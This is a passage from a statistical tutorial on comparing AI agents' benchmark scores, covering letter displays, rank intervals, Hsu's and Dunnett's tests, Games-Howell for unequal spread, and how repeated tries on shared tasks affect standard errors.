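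The sets contain four pairs: B–E, D–E, E–G and D–G. B–E and D–E are equivalent by their true means. The other two pairs are not, because G's true mean is 1.0 above those of D and E, and only differences smaller than 1.0 count as equivalent. G's estimated mean was too low by chance, which made both errors more likely. A Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs would have prevented both false claims, but it would also have removed the two correct ones.

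In the running example, none of the five agents' pairs passes the equivalence test with a 5-point margin, so each agent gets its own letter. In a standard display, five separate letters would mean that every pair differs significantly, but here they mean only that the runs have not shown any two agents to be within 5 points of each other. The caption therefore has to name the test and the margin.

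## Can the letters sort agents into tiers, rank them or name the best?

The letters don't always sort agents into tiers, although readers often treat the a's as the top tier and the b's as the tier below. In the running example, the test separates A from D but separates neither of them from B, so B would belong to both tiers.

If A is in the same tier as B, and B is in the same tier as D, then A and D must be in the same tier too. Non-significance isn't transitive in this way, because small differences can add up to a significant one. A leads B by 6 points and B leads D by 6, both below the threshold of 7.15, but A leads D by 12, which is above it. B's true mean could equal A's, equal D's or lie between them, and we can't tell which from these runs.

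Cribbie and Keselman (2003), in *Pairwise multiple comparisons*, regard such results as a defect because the results seem to place B in two populations. They also concede that a researcher may suspend judgement about B. A label like ab indicates this suspended judgement.

### Methods that force separate groups

Overlapping letters can make a display useless for sorting agents. *ScottKnott* (Jelihovschi, Faria and Allaman, 2014) compares the yields of 16 sorghum varieties, with five measurements of each. Tukey's test gives 12 of the 16 the label abc, and only 3 of the 120 pairs differ significantly.

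Plant breeders who want groups without overlap often use the Scott-Knott algorithm. It sorts the means, tries every cut between neighbours and keeps the one that puts the most variation between the two sides. For k means, it then calculates

λ = π / (2(π − 2)) × B / σ̂²

where B is the between-group sum of squares for that cut and σ̂² estimates the variance of a single mean. If λ exceeds the 5% critical value of a chi-squared distribution with k/(π − 2) degrees of freedom, the algorithm makes the cut and repeats the process on each side. It assumes scores that follow the bell curve and equal run counts, so C has to be left out here:

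| Agents considered | Best cut | λ | Critical value | Cut made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, E | between B and D | 49.7 | 8.7 | yes |
| A, B | between A and B | 7.2 | 5.5 | yes |
| D, E | between D and E | 18.6 | 5.5 | yes |

Each agent ends up in a group of its own. The algorithm separates the agents more clearly than Tukey-Kramer does, mainly because it requires less evidence to do so. Once only two agents remain, it separates them if they are about 2.0 standard errors apart, much as an unadjusted test would.

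Jelihovschi and colleagues warn that the 5% error rate applies to each cut, not to the algorithm as a whole. In simulations they cite, between 3.6% and 6.6% of experiments contained a false difference, close to the nominal 5%. However, those simulations appear to cover only treatments that are all equal. If ten agents formed five well-separated pairs of equal agents, the chance of at least one false cut would be about 21%.

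On the sorghum data, Scott-Knott makes one cut, between the ninth and tenth varieties. Tukey's test did not separate 60 of the 63 pairs that this cut puts in different groups. Another clustering method also found two main groups but moved three varieties from one to the other. According to the paper, varieties in different groups don't necessarily differ significantly.

A second approach, due to Dayton, compares whole patterns of equal and unequal means. Each gap between neighbouring means either is a boundary or isn't, so k means allow 2^(k−1) patterns, or 16 for five agents. The method gives each pattern a score, Akaike's information criterion, and picks the lowest. With a common spread, the score is, apart from a constant,

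N ln(SS/N) + 2m

where N is the number of runs, m is the number of distinct means in the pattern, and SS is the sum of squared distances between the runs and the means that the pattern assigns them. The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalizes extra groups.

For the five agents, the best-scoring pattern is A, then B, then C and D together, then E. The second-best pattern groups C with B instead, and its score is only 0.5 higher (lower is better). The method has to assign C to a tier even though five runs provide little evidence for choosing between the two patterns. The penalty is also mild, so a pattern that separates two agents beats one that joins them once they are about 1.4 standard errors apart.

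### How often does each method find the true pattern?

Cribbie (2003), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons*, measured how often several methods find every real difference and no false ones, using 5,000 simulated data sets per condition. The table gives the percentages for an average of 25 observations per group, in conditions with equal group sizes or equal variances. The pattern comparison ran only after a significant overall test.

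| Method | 4 groups, some differ | 7 groups, some differ | 4 groups, all equal | 7 groups, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted tests | 18.9 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| Tukey | 9.9 | 2.7 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| REGWQ | 14.2 | 5.1 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 15.1 | 6.1 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Pattern comparison | 26.0 | 7.3 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Cribbie concludes that researchers should consider pattern comparison or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. That follows if missing a difference is as bad as reporting a false one, because the scoring weights the two errors equally. But a missed difference in a Tukey display doesn't imply that the means are equal, whereas a pattern explicitly classifies certain means as equal. When some of the means differed, the chosen pattern contained at least one error in 74% of data sets with four groups and 93% with seven.

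Cribbie and Keselman found that the pattern comparison recognized five equal means 94% of the time with the preliminary overall test, but only about 40% of the time without it. The test provides the weak kind of control described earlier, so a single outlying agent can remove the protection.

With ordinary sample sizes, no method does well on a demanding pattern of means. Cribbie and Keselman estimate that the protected pattern comparison needs about 320 observations per group to succeed 80% of the time when five means all differ and the closest pairs are about 0.23 standard deviations apart. A stepwise familywise method needs about 460.

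### The ranks that the results support

The pairwise results can't fix a complete order, but they do limit each agent's rank. Agents that are significantly better must rank above it, and agents that are significantly worse must rank below it. With k agents, the possible ranks therefore run

from 1 + (number significantly better) to k − (number significantly worse).

| Agent | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Possible ranks |
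|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | D, E | 1–3 |
| B | none | E | 1–4 |
| C | none | none | 1–5 |
| D | A | E | 2–4 |
| E | A, B, D | none | 4–5 |

These intervals hold jointly at 95% because, as explained earlier, every significant difference has the correct sign in at least 95% of evaluations. In those evaluations the counts are correct, and all five true ranks lie inside their intervals. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks* proves this. In the proof, agents with equal true means share a set of ranks, and each agent's interval must cover the whole set.

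A rank interval contains less information than the comparisons behind it. The intervals for A and D overlap at ranks 2 and 3, yet A is significantly better than D. Together, the four significant differences are consistent with 15 of the 120 possible orders of five agents.

The same paper measures "rankability", an estimate of the share of pairs whose true means differ. Rankability calculated from these intervals is the share of pairs that the test separates, here 4 out of 10. We can be 95% confident that the true share is at least that large.

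### Ranking hospitals and language models

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks* applies the method to abdominal aneurysm surgery at 61 Dutch hospitals with at least 54 patients each. Almost every hospital could hold almost any position when ranked by deaths within 30 days, and the rankability was about 0.002. The hospitals differed more in the type of surgery they performed, and only 17 of the 61 could be first in that ranking.

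A later version of the paper argues that the mortality intervals were wide because the hospitals hardly differed, not because the method lacked power. It cites a separate test for differences, which gave a p-value of 0.951. But a non-significant result can't by itself establish that the hospitals hardly differed, as the previous section explained.

Plain Tukey intervals are wider than necessary. In simulations with ten institutions, they covered all the true ranks in at least 99 of 100 data sets. The step-by-step version mentioned earlier, which lowers the cutoff after each round of significant results, never gives a longer interval, but the gain is small. In the surgery-type ranking, it shortened five of the 61 intervals by one rank. It changes nothing in the running example, because the second cutoff is about 2.7 standard errors and the remaining pair closest to significance, C and E, differs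 by 2.48.

Rescaling helps more, but it assumes that no two true means are exactly equal, so the only possible mistake is declaring a difference in the wrong direction. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks* calculates that, with ten equally precise means, running Tukey's test at the 15.8% level still gives 95% joint coverage of the ranks. This lowers the cutoff from 3.16 to about 2.7 standard errors. At the 90% level, rescaled intervals for type of surgery left only 7 hospitals that could rank first.

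Resampling the scores and recording how the ranks change fails when agents are close. One such method, meant to cover all the true ranks 95% of the time, did so only 37% of the time for ten nearly equal institutions. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that when some models tied in simulated leaderboards, intervals from resampling had an average coverage of 66%, compared with 98% for intervals based on counting significant differences.

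*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the counting rule to language models using human preference data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, apply it to 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In their largest analysis, the intervals shrink to single ranks, even for models in the middle whose accuracies barely differ. They therefore suggest counting only differences larger than a margin, such as 2 percentage points. In the running example, a 5-point margin would leave only two differences, A over E and B over E, so D could hold any rank.

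Most of the intervals in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* are valid for one model at a time. They are shorter than intervals with joint coverage, which hold for all models at once, but the paper notes that they don't support selection after ranking. Someone who picks the top agent from the table and quotes its interval needs joint coverage.

### Tiers and win counts

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) defines tiers that do follow from pairwise results. An agent's tier is one plus the number of established differences in the longest chain above it. A, B and C are in tier 1, D is in tier 2 because A beats it, and E is in tier 3 because A beats D and D beats E.

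We can conclude that an agent in tier s has a true rank of s or worse, but not that every agent in tier 1 is better than every agent in tier 2. The test hasn't shown that B or C beats D, and C is in the top tier only because five runs were too few to show that any other agent beats it.

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) describes competitions that instead rank algorithms by their number of significant wins. In the example, A has two wins, B and D have one each, and C and E have none. C would tie for last with E even though C's mean is 12 points higher, and D would rank above C even though D's mean is lower. According to the paper, ties also become more common as the number of algorithms grows. Ranking by wins favors agents with many runs, whereas having few runs only widens an agent's rank interval.

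### Which agent is best?

Agents A, B and C share the letter a. A has the highest observed mean, and B and C are the only other agents that the test has not shown to be worse than A. The rank intervals of all three start at 1. With at least 95% confidence, the best agent is one of these three.

The candidates for best are the agents that no other agent significantly beats. With unequal run counts, they may not include every agent that shares a letter with the top one. Suppose C's mean were 73 instead of 62 (another invented number). C would then have the highest mean and would share a letter with D, 13 points behind, because the threshold for that pair is 13.4. But D would still be significantly worse than A, so D couldn't be the best.

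An evaluator who only wants to know which agent is best can get a sharper answer from **Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best** (MCB). For each agent, the method estimates its true mean minus the highest true mean among the others. This difference is positive for the best agent and negative for the rest. When run counts are equal, the interval runs

from min(0, g − d × SE) to max(0, g + d × SE)

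where g is the observed version of the difference, SE is the standard error of a difference between two means, and d is the cutoff. An agent whose interval ends at zero can't be the best, except in a tie.

The cutoff is lower than Tukey's because it has to cover only four one-sided comparisons instead of ten two-sided ones. Apart from ties, exactly one of the statements "A is best", "B is best" and so on is true. *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths* (Finner, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as one that "naturally partitions". Only the agent that really is best can be falsely excluded, and only if it falls too far behind one of the other four.

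When agents have different numbers of runs, each agent has its own cutoff, according to JMP. In the example, the cutoff is about 2.2 for agents with 30 runs and just under 2.0 for C, compared with 2.77 for Tukey-Kramer.

| Agent | Observed lead over the best other agent | 95% interval | Could be best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 to 12 | yes |
| B | −6 | −12 to 0 | no |
| C | −10 | −21 to 0 | no |
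| D | −12 | −18 to 0 | no |
| E | −22 | −28 to 0 | no |

Hsu's method identifies A as the best agent, while the letters leave three candidates. B is 2.32 standard errors behind A, and C is 2.07 behind, just enough to rule it out. Minitab's *What is Hsu's MCB* attributes the method's extra power to the smaller number of comparisons it makes. But the method doesn't show how B compares with E. The interval for A also stops at zero, so it doesn't guarantee A a lead of any particular size.

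The method combines two older approaches to selection. *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (Hsu, 1984) shows that the upper limits imply subset selection, which returns a set of agents likely to include the best. The lower limits imply indifference-zone selection, which picks one agent and aims to pick the best whenever the best agent's true lead is large enough to matter. The lower limits are useful when several candidates remain. If the interval for the chosen agent started at −2, that agent would be at most 2 points below the true best.

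All of this assumes that the evaluator fixed the run counts in advance. An evaluator who can choose which agent to run next after seeing each result may find the best one with fewer runs. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) describes an algorithm of this kind that needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard algorithm to identify the best model 95% of the time.

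To certify A and B as the top group among five agents, the evaluator has to show that each beats C, D and E. That takes only six one-sided comparisons, because the order within each group doesn't matter. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards* takes this approach and picks the candidate group from pilot data before the main evaluation. In the five-agent example, the claim would fail because B leads C by less than one standard error.

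### Comparing agents with a baseline

**Dunnett's test** compares each of the other agents with one control that the evaluator names in advance, such as the agent already in use. With five agents, this takes four comparisons instead of ten. According to JMP, Dunnett's thresholds fall between those of unadjusted t tests and Tukey-Kramer.

Suppose E is the baseline and the evaluator wants to know which agents beat it. The one-sided cutoff is about 2.2 standard errors, so all four other agents do, including C, whose lead of 2.48 standard errors was too small to be significant under Tukey-Kramer. A two-sided test, which can also detect agents worse than the baseline, has a cutoff of about 2.5, and C's lead is very close to that cutoff. The evaluator therefore has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the scores.

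The baseline takes part in every comparison, so it should have more runs than the other agents. With four other agents and a fixed total number of runs, the standard errors are smallest when the baseline has about twice as many runs as each of the others.

Dunnett's test can also give a rank interval for a single agent chosen in advance. The evaluator makes that agent the control, runs the two-sided test and counts the significant differences as before.

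### Matching the procedure to the question

| Question | Procedure | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs differ, and by how much? | Tukey-Kramer with simultaneous intervals | A beats D; A, B and D beat E |
| Which ranks could each agent hold? | Count the Tukey-Kramer results | A 1–3, B 1–4, C 1–5, D 2–4, E 4–5 |
| Which agent is best? | Hsu's comparison with the best | A |
| Which agents beat baseline E? | One-sided Dunnett test | A, B, C and D |
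| What is a plausible grouping without overlap? | Scott-Knott (equal runs) or pattern comparison, as exploration | A; B; C and D; E (pattern comparison) |

The evaluator should choose the question before seeing the scores. Switching to Hsu's method because three agents share the letter a adds a second opportunity to find a winner by chance. Rank intervals do not have to be chosen in advance if the evaluator has already planned a Tukey-Kramer test, because they follow from the same ten results and add no further risk of error. An evaluator who wants Tukey-Kramer, Hsu and Dunnett results in one report can keep the overall error rate at 5% by running each at a third of that level.

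## What happens when some agents' scores vary more than others'?

The Tukey-Kramer test allows for different numbers of runs per agent, but it uses the same pooled standard deviation, s, for every pair. When agents differ in spread, s is too small for those whose scores vary most and too large for those whose scores vary least.

Suppose agent C has a standard deviation of 20 points and the other four still have 10. C supplies only 4 of the 120 degrees of freedom, so its extra noise barely changes the pooled value:

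s² = (116 × 10² + 4 × 20²) / 120 = 110, so s is about 10.5

For C and E, the test then uses a standard error of 10.5 × √(1/5 + 1/30), or about 5.1 points. The real standard error is √(20²/5 + 10²/30), or about 9.1. The test's threshold of 14 points should equal 2.77 standard errors but equals only about 1.5. If C and E had equal true means, the test would separate them about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the spreads were equal.

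The size and kind of error a noisy agent causes depend on how many runs it has. In the table, each of the five agents has 30 runs, and the standard deviation is 20 for C and 10 for the others. The third column assumes all five true means are equal.

| Runs of C | Pooled s | Chance of at least one false difference | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gap between D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 20% | 83% |
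| 30 | 12.6 | 7% | 65% |
| 120 | 15.9 | 0.2% | 31% |

If C has 5 runs, its mean is very imprecise, but its scores have little influence on the pooled standard deviation s, so the test often marks chance gaps between C and the other agents as significant. If C has 120 runs, its scores largely determine s, and the test treats every agent's scores as almost as variable as C's. It then reports almost no false differences but also misses many real ones.

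The last column compares D and E, whose scores are the same in all three rows. The gap needed for significance still rises from 7.5 points to 11.3, so their observed gap of 10 is significant in the first two rows but not in the third. The change comes from C's scores, which a reader interested only in D and E would have no reason to check.

Equal run counts keep the error rate fairly close to 5%, but if the counts are unequal, adding runs in the same proportions doesn't lower the error rate. If C had 500 runs and the others 3,000 each, the chance of a false difference would still be about 20%.

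### Why agents differ in spread

With pass-or-fail scores, agents with different success rates usually have different variances. The score of a run that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time, more than five times the 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

In a hypothetical report on five agents with 100 runs each, three agents succeed about 50% of the time, one 82% and one 95%. The Tukey-Kramer threshold is about 17 percentage points for every pair. A threshold based on each pair's own spread would be about 20 points for two agents near 50%, but only about 12 for the two best agents. The test therefore calls differences between the agents near 50% significant too easily, and it doesn't find the 13-point gap between the two best agents significant.

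Graded scores can differ in spread too, because some agents nearly finish a task in one run and complete little of it in the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, ran each agent three times on an expense reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in the third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time. The benchmark reset the software to the same state before each run, so the environment did not cause the swings.

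Averaging over a whole benchmark makes the swings much smaller. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts from three models, with two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The overall pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) repeated runs on two other benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, and found that stability depended on the difficulty of the tasks and the capability of the model. The scores of strong and weak agents are therefore likely to vary by different amounts.

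A few runs can't show whether agents' spreads differ. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the standard deviation over three full runs was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6. The first variance is about three times the second. But with three runs each, two equally variable agents would differ by at least that much about half the time, and the ratio would have to reach 39 to be significant in a standard 5% test. An evaluator who uses Tukey-Kramer whenever a test for unequal spread is not significant will therefore often choose it merely because there were few runs.

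### The Games-Howell test

The **Games-Howell test** (1976) drops the pooled standard deviation. It declares agents i and j different if

|mean_i − mean_j| ≥ (q/√2) × √(s_i²/n_i + s_j²/n_j)

where s_i is the standard deviation of agent i's own runs. The cutoff q still comes from the studentized range for all k agents, but each pair now has its own degrees of freedom:

ν_ij = (s_i²/n_i + s_j²/n_j)² / [ (s_i²/n_i)²/(n_i − 1) + (s_j²/n_j)²/(n_j − 1) ]

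This is Welch's formula, also used in the two-sample t test for unequal variances. When nearly all the uncertainty comes from one agent's scores, the formula gives approximately that agent's own degrees of freedom.

For C and E, the variances of the two means are 20²/5 = 80 and 10²/30 = 3.3, so the standard error of the difference is √83.3, or about 9.1 points. The degrees of freedom are 83.3² / (80²/4 + 3.3²/29), or about 4.3, because C's five runs contribute almost all of the variance. With five agents and 4.3 degrees of freedom, q is about 6.04 and q/√2 is about 4.27. The threshold is 4.27 × 9.1, or about 39 points.

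| Pair | Tukey-Kramer threshold | Games-Howell threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with 30 runs | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| C and any other agent | 14.0 | 39.0 |

The corrected standard error alone would raise the threshold for C from 14 to about 25 points. The rest of the increase comes from the imprecision of estimating C's spread from five runs.

Both tests separate the same four pairs here, so the letters don't change. But the interval for C minus E is much wider under Games-Howell (−27 to 51) than under Tukey-Kramer (roughly −2 to 26). If C's mean had been 65 instead of 62, C would have been significantly better than E under Tukey-Kramer, even though the evidence would be very weak under Games-Howell. With 30 runs of C and the same standard deviation, the Games-Howell threshold would be about 11.6 points, just below the observed gap of 12.

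When the spreads really are equal, the test's extra protection makes differences harder to detect, mainly for agents with few runs. In the original example, where every agent has a standard deviation of 10, the test would raise the threshold from 13.4 points to about 18.8 for pairs that include C, which has few runs. For pairs of agents with 30 runs each, the threshold would rise only from 7.15 to 7.3.

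*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of how random exploration affects training, uses the Games-Howell test because results vary more under some training configurations than others.

### What simulations show

Simulations confirm that the worst case is a small group with a large spread. In *An updated recommendation for multiple comparisons*, Sauder and DeMars (2019) tested the 18 procedures in the statistics package SPSS. They simulated three, five or seven groups, with either 60 observations in each or between 20 and 100. The variances were either equal or differed by a factor of up to seven, and each of the 15 conditions had 1,000 data sets. Some of the true means were equal and others differed, so each condition could produce both false positives and missed differences.

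When the smallest group had the largest variance, only four procedures, all designed for unequal variances, controlled the error rate for every number of groups: Games-Howell, Tamhane's T2, and Dunnett's T3 and C. Among the other procedures, which included Tukey's, the error rate reached 48%. When the largest group had the largest variance, most of the ordinary procedures were too conservative.

Sauder and DeMars recommend routinely using one of the four, and found Games-Howell slightly more powerful than the other three. They also found that it loses little power compared with Tukey's test when there are many observations. With five equal groups of 60 and equal variances, both tests detected individual real differences between 69% and 72% of the time.

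Klein and Bittmann (2025) give similar advice in *Pairwise comparisons of means with unequal variances in Stata*, based on 300,000 simulated data sets. They used three or five groups, sizes from 10 to 200, and variance ratios from 1 to about 100. For each method, they checked how often all its intervals contained the true differences. They conclude that the best method depends on the situation, but that Stata users should generally avoid Tukey's test and use Games-Howell until Stata offers robust standard errors for these comparisons.

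A third study, Liu's (2025) master's thesis *The Performance of Robust Procedures for Multiple Comparison Tests under Heteroscedasticity*, is less favourable to Games-Howell. It compared 14 methods on three groups under 51 conditions, with 5,000 data sets each. When the group sizes were 10, 30 and 50 and the smallest group had the largest spread, the classical tests, including Tukey's, falsely separated that group from another in up to about 40% of data sets. Games-Howell stayed near 2.5% but had the lowest power of the robust methods.

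The thesis also shows that a noisy group can affect comparisons between the other groups. In one set of conditions, the groups had 50, 30 and 30 observations, and one of the groups of 30 was by far the most variable. As its spread grew, the classical tests' power to detect a large difference between the other two groups fell to zero, while the robust methods' power stayed at about 80% or more.

These conditions are more extreme than their labels suggest. The thesis describes the largest difference in spread as a variance ratio of 16, but it uses the same numbers as standard deviations when calculating effect sizes. The variance ratio was therefore probably 256, far more than the variance ratio of about 5 between agents with success rates of 50% and 95%.

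### Is Games-Howell too strict or too lenient?

The 2.5% error rate that Liu reports for Games-Howell does not show that the test is conservative. Liu calls it conservative because 2.5% is well below 5%, but the thesis's rates are for individual pairs, even though it labels them familywise. With three equal groups, a test with an exact 5% familywise rate should falsely separate any particular pair about 2% of the time, so 2.5% is slightly above the target.

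The ranking by power also needs care because the most powerful methods in the thesis compare two groups with a control. They therefore correct for two comparisons instead of three, and several had error rates above 5% for a single pair. Sauder and DeMars ranked Games-Howell first because they compared it with other all-pairs tests for unequal variances.

Games-Howell may also be too lenient in some cases. Liu cites Tamhane's 1979 comparison of methods, among other sources, for the risk that the familywise error rate sometimes exceeds its nominal level. Liu's thesis also describes simulations by Hasler (2013), with 100,000 data sets, in which Games-Howell was conservative for some combinations of sample sizes and spreads and lenient for others.

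Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. The smallest group in Sauder and DeMars's simulations had 20 observations, enough for a reasonable estimate of its spread. With only a few runs, an estimate of spread can be far too low by chance. Games-Howell allows for this through its degrees of freedom, but calculates them from the same unreliable estimate. Nobody has proved a general guarantee for Games-Howell like the one Hayter proved for Tukey-Kramer under equal variances.

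On this evidence, Games-Howell is a sensible default when every agent has about 20 runs or more. For an agent like C, an evaluator who wants more protection can use Dunnett's C or Tamhane's T2 (Klein and Bittmann also give both formulas). Both keep the Games-Howell standard error but raise the cutoff, so the threshold for C and E rises from 39 points to about 40 with Dunnett's C and about 48 with Tamhane's T2. *A Review of Simultaneous Pairwise Multiple Comparisons* (Games, Keselman and Rogan, 1983) likewise recommends choosing among Games-Howell, Dunnett's and Cochran's procedures, because methods that assume equal variances aren't robust when variances differ.

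### Robust variance estimates

A second remedy keeps a single cutoff for all pairs and changes only the standard errors. It computes them with a **sandwich estimator**, which estimates the variance of each agent's mean from the scatter of that agent's own runs. For a plain comparison of means, the version called HC3 simplifies to s_i²/(n_i − 1), whereas Games-Howell uses s_i²/n_i.

*A Robust Procedure for Comparing Multiple Means under Heteroscedasticity in Unbalanced Designs* (Herberich, Sikorski and Hothorn, 2010) combines HC3 with the max-t test, which takes its cutoff from the joint distribution of all the pairwise statistics and so allows for their correlations. The paper compares this combination with Tukey-Kramer on four groups of unequal size, with 60 to 240 observations in total and either bell-shaped or skewed data.

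| Where the spread is larger | Tukey-Kramer | Max-t with HC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all groups | close to 5% | close to 5% |
| Larger groups | conservative | close to 5% |
| Smaller groups | far above 5% | above 5% with 60 observations, close to 5% with more |

The results for skewed data followed the same pattern. The robust test also found more real differences when the larger groups had the larger spread. Tukey-Kramer found more when the smaller groups had the larger spread, but only because it no longer controlled false positives.

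Herberich and colleagues then reanalysed the fatty acids of 93 bacterial strains in six groups. In one comparison, Tukey-Kramer found a difference between two groups that the robust test did not (p = 0.13). For other fatty acids, the robust test found differences that Tukey-Kramer had missed. If the robust results are right, ignoring unequal spread caused errors in both directions.

The running example shows why the method needs a moderate number of runs. HC3 gives the difference between C and E a standard error of about 10.2 points, larger than the Games-Howell value. But the usual R code bases the cutoff on all 120 degrees of freedom, although C's spread is estimated from only 4, so the threshold is about 28 points instead of 39. If C and E had equal true means, the test would declare them different between 3% and 4% of the time, several times more often than it should.

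Later simulations by Hothorn and Hasler (2023), which Liu reviews, fit this explanation. HC3 controlled the familywise error rate accurately with 20 observations per group. With fewer than 10 per group, Hothorn and Hasler preferred methods that give each comparison its own degrees of freedom.

An evaluator may also know that some agents' scores have the same variance, for example because the agents are versions of the same model. *Multiple Contrast Tests in the Presence of Partial Heteroskedasticity* examines this case with a field trial that has 15 treatment means but only five different variances. Pooling the variance within each set of agents gives a steadier estimate than treating every agent separately, and it keeps a noisy agent from affecting the estimates for other sets. The evaluator should choose the sets before seeing the scores.

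### Skewed and bounded scores

The theory behind all these tests assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but agents' scores often don't. Pass-or-fail results take only two values, graded scores cluster near 0 or 100, and costs and completion times often have a long upper tail.

Unlike unequal spread, non-normal scores become less of a problem as runs accumulate, because the average of many independent runs approaches a bell curve even when the individual scores don't. This happens slowly for an agent near the top or bottom of the scale. An agent with a 95% success rate has a 77% chance of succeeding in all of 5 runs and a 21% chance of succeeding in all of 30. When every run succeeds, the agent's estimated standard deviation is zero, so Games-Howell treats its success rate as known perfectly. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record before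 calculating the mean and standard deviation.

Rare collapses cause a similar problem with graded scores. Suppose an agent scores about 80 in 90% of runs and 10 in the rest (invented numbers). Its true mean is 73 and its standard deviation is about 21. A set of five runs will contain no collapse 59% of the time, and its average will then be near 80 with hardly any spread. Neither Games-Howell nor HC3 can correct for a failure that hasn't appeared in the data. With 30 runs, the chance of seeing no collapse falls to about 4%.

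The action-noise study addresses non-normal scores by citing early simulations in which Games-Howell tolerated them well, especially with equal group sizes. It also cites evidence for lowering the significance level to 0.01 so that the actual error rate stays below 0.05. This precaution reduces power, but the loss matters little when the gaps between agents are large.

Switching to a test based on ranks only partly solves the problem. Rank tests don't require a bell curve, but as Herberich and colleagues point out, they still assume that all groups' scores have the same shape, and therefore the same spread. If one agent's scores vary more than another's, a rank test can find a difference between them even when their means are equal. For costs or times, taking logarithms often makes both the shape and the spread more uniform, but the test then compares averages of the logarithms. An agent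 that is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive can have a lower average logarithm than another agent and still have a higher average cost.

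## What counts as an independent observation when agents share tasks and seeds?

The Tukey-Kramer test assumes that all runs are independent, both within and between agents. Agent evaluations often break this assumption in two ways, with opposite effects. When an agent tries the same task several times, its scores on that task tend to be alike, so the test overstates the amount of evidence. When several agents try the same tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and a test that ignores this has less power to detect differences between agents.

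### Repeated tries on one task

Suppose a benchmark has 89 tasks and an agent tries each one five times, which makes 445 tries (these numbers are invented). An agent that fails a task on the first try will probably fail it on the second, so the later tries add less information than the first. The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) measures this. It is the correlation between two tries on the same task, or equivalently the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. With m tasks and r tries at each, the tries carry as much information about the agent's mean as

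m × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ICC)

independent ones. If the ICC is 0.6, that is 445/3.4, or about 131. The true standard error of the agent's mean is then √3.4, or about 1.8, times the value for 445 independent runs.

Extra tries can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Even with unlimited tries at each of the 89 tasks, the agent's mean would be no more precise than one from about 148 (89/0.6) independent tries. If the agent always gets the same score on the same task, the ICC is 1 and tries after the first add no information.

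### What cancels when two agents face the same tasks

The figure of 131 applies to the mean of one agent. In a comparison of two agents on the same tasks, part of the dependence cancels. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = agent's mean + task's effect on all agents + agent's particular strength or weakness on the task + noise in the single try

The second part is the same for both agents, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it, but the third part remains. If one agent is better at using the software library that a task requires, it has that advantage in all five tries, so repeating the task doesn't average it out.

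Suppose both agents pass about half their tries. The variance of one try is then 2,500 in squared percentage points, and an ICC of 0.6 means that tasks account for 1,500 of it. Suppose also that 1,000 of this task variance affects all agents alike and 500 is particular to each agent (this split is also invented). The remaining 1,000 of the total is noise. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two agents under five analyses.

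| Analysis | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| All 445 tries treated as independent, tasks not matched | 3.4 |
| One average per task, tasks not matched | 6.2 |
| Tasks matched, but all 445 tries counted separately | 2.6 |
| One average per task, tasks matched | 4.0 |
| Tasks matched, conclusions limited to these 89 tasks | 2.1 |

The fourth row is the right one for an evaluator who wants to know which agent does better on tasks of this kind. The first row comes fairly close to it only because two mistakes partly offset each other. Ignoring the repeated tries makes the standard error too small, and ignoring the shared tasks makes it too large. The first mistake is larger here, as it is with five tries per task whenever the variance that affects all agents alike is less than four times the variance particular to each agent.

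The last row applies only when the 89 tasks are all that matter, as in a fixed entrance exam. An agent's particular strengths on those tasks are then part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and the only noise comes from variation between tries. But most people who read a leaderboard want to know how the agents would perform on other tasks.

### The Terminal-Bench leaderboard

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark has 89 tasks, with at least five tries at each. A 2026 analysis of its public leaderboard data compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents, giving every task equal weight. To estimate how much the scores vary, it used a **task-clustered bootstrap**, which repeatedly draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the tries at each drawn task together, and recalculates the scores.

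For tasks with enough tries, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.5 and 0.8. Confidence intervals that treated all 52,104 tries as independent would have been about half as wide as they should be. Of the 25 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking, 24 did not differ significantly, and only five points separated rank 5 (67%) from rank 13 (62%). The comparison needed more tasks rather than more tries, because the agents were fairly consistent from one try to the next.

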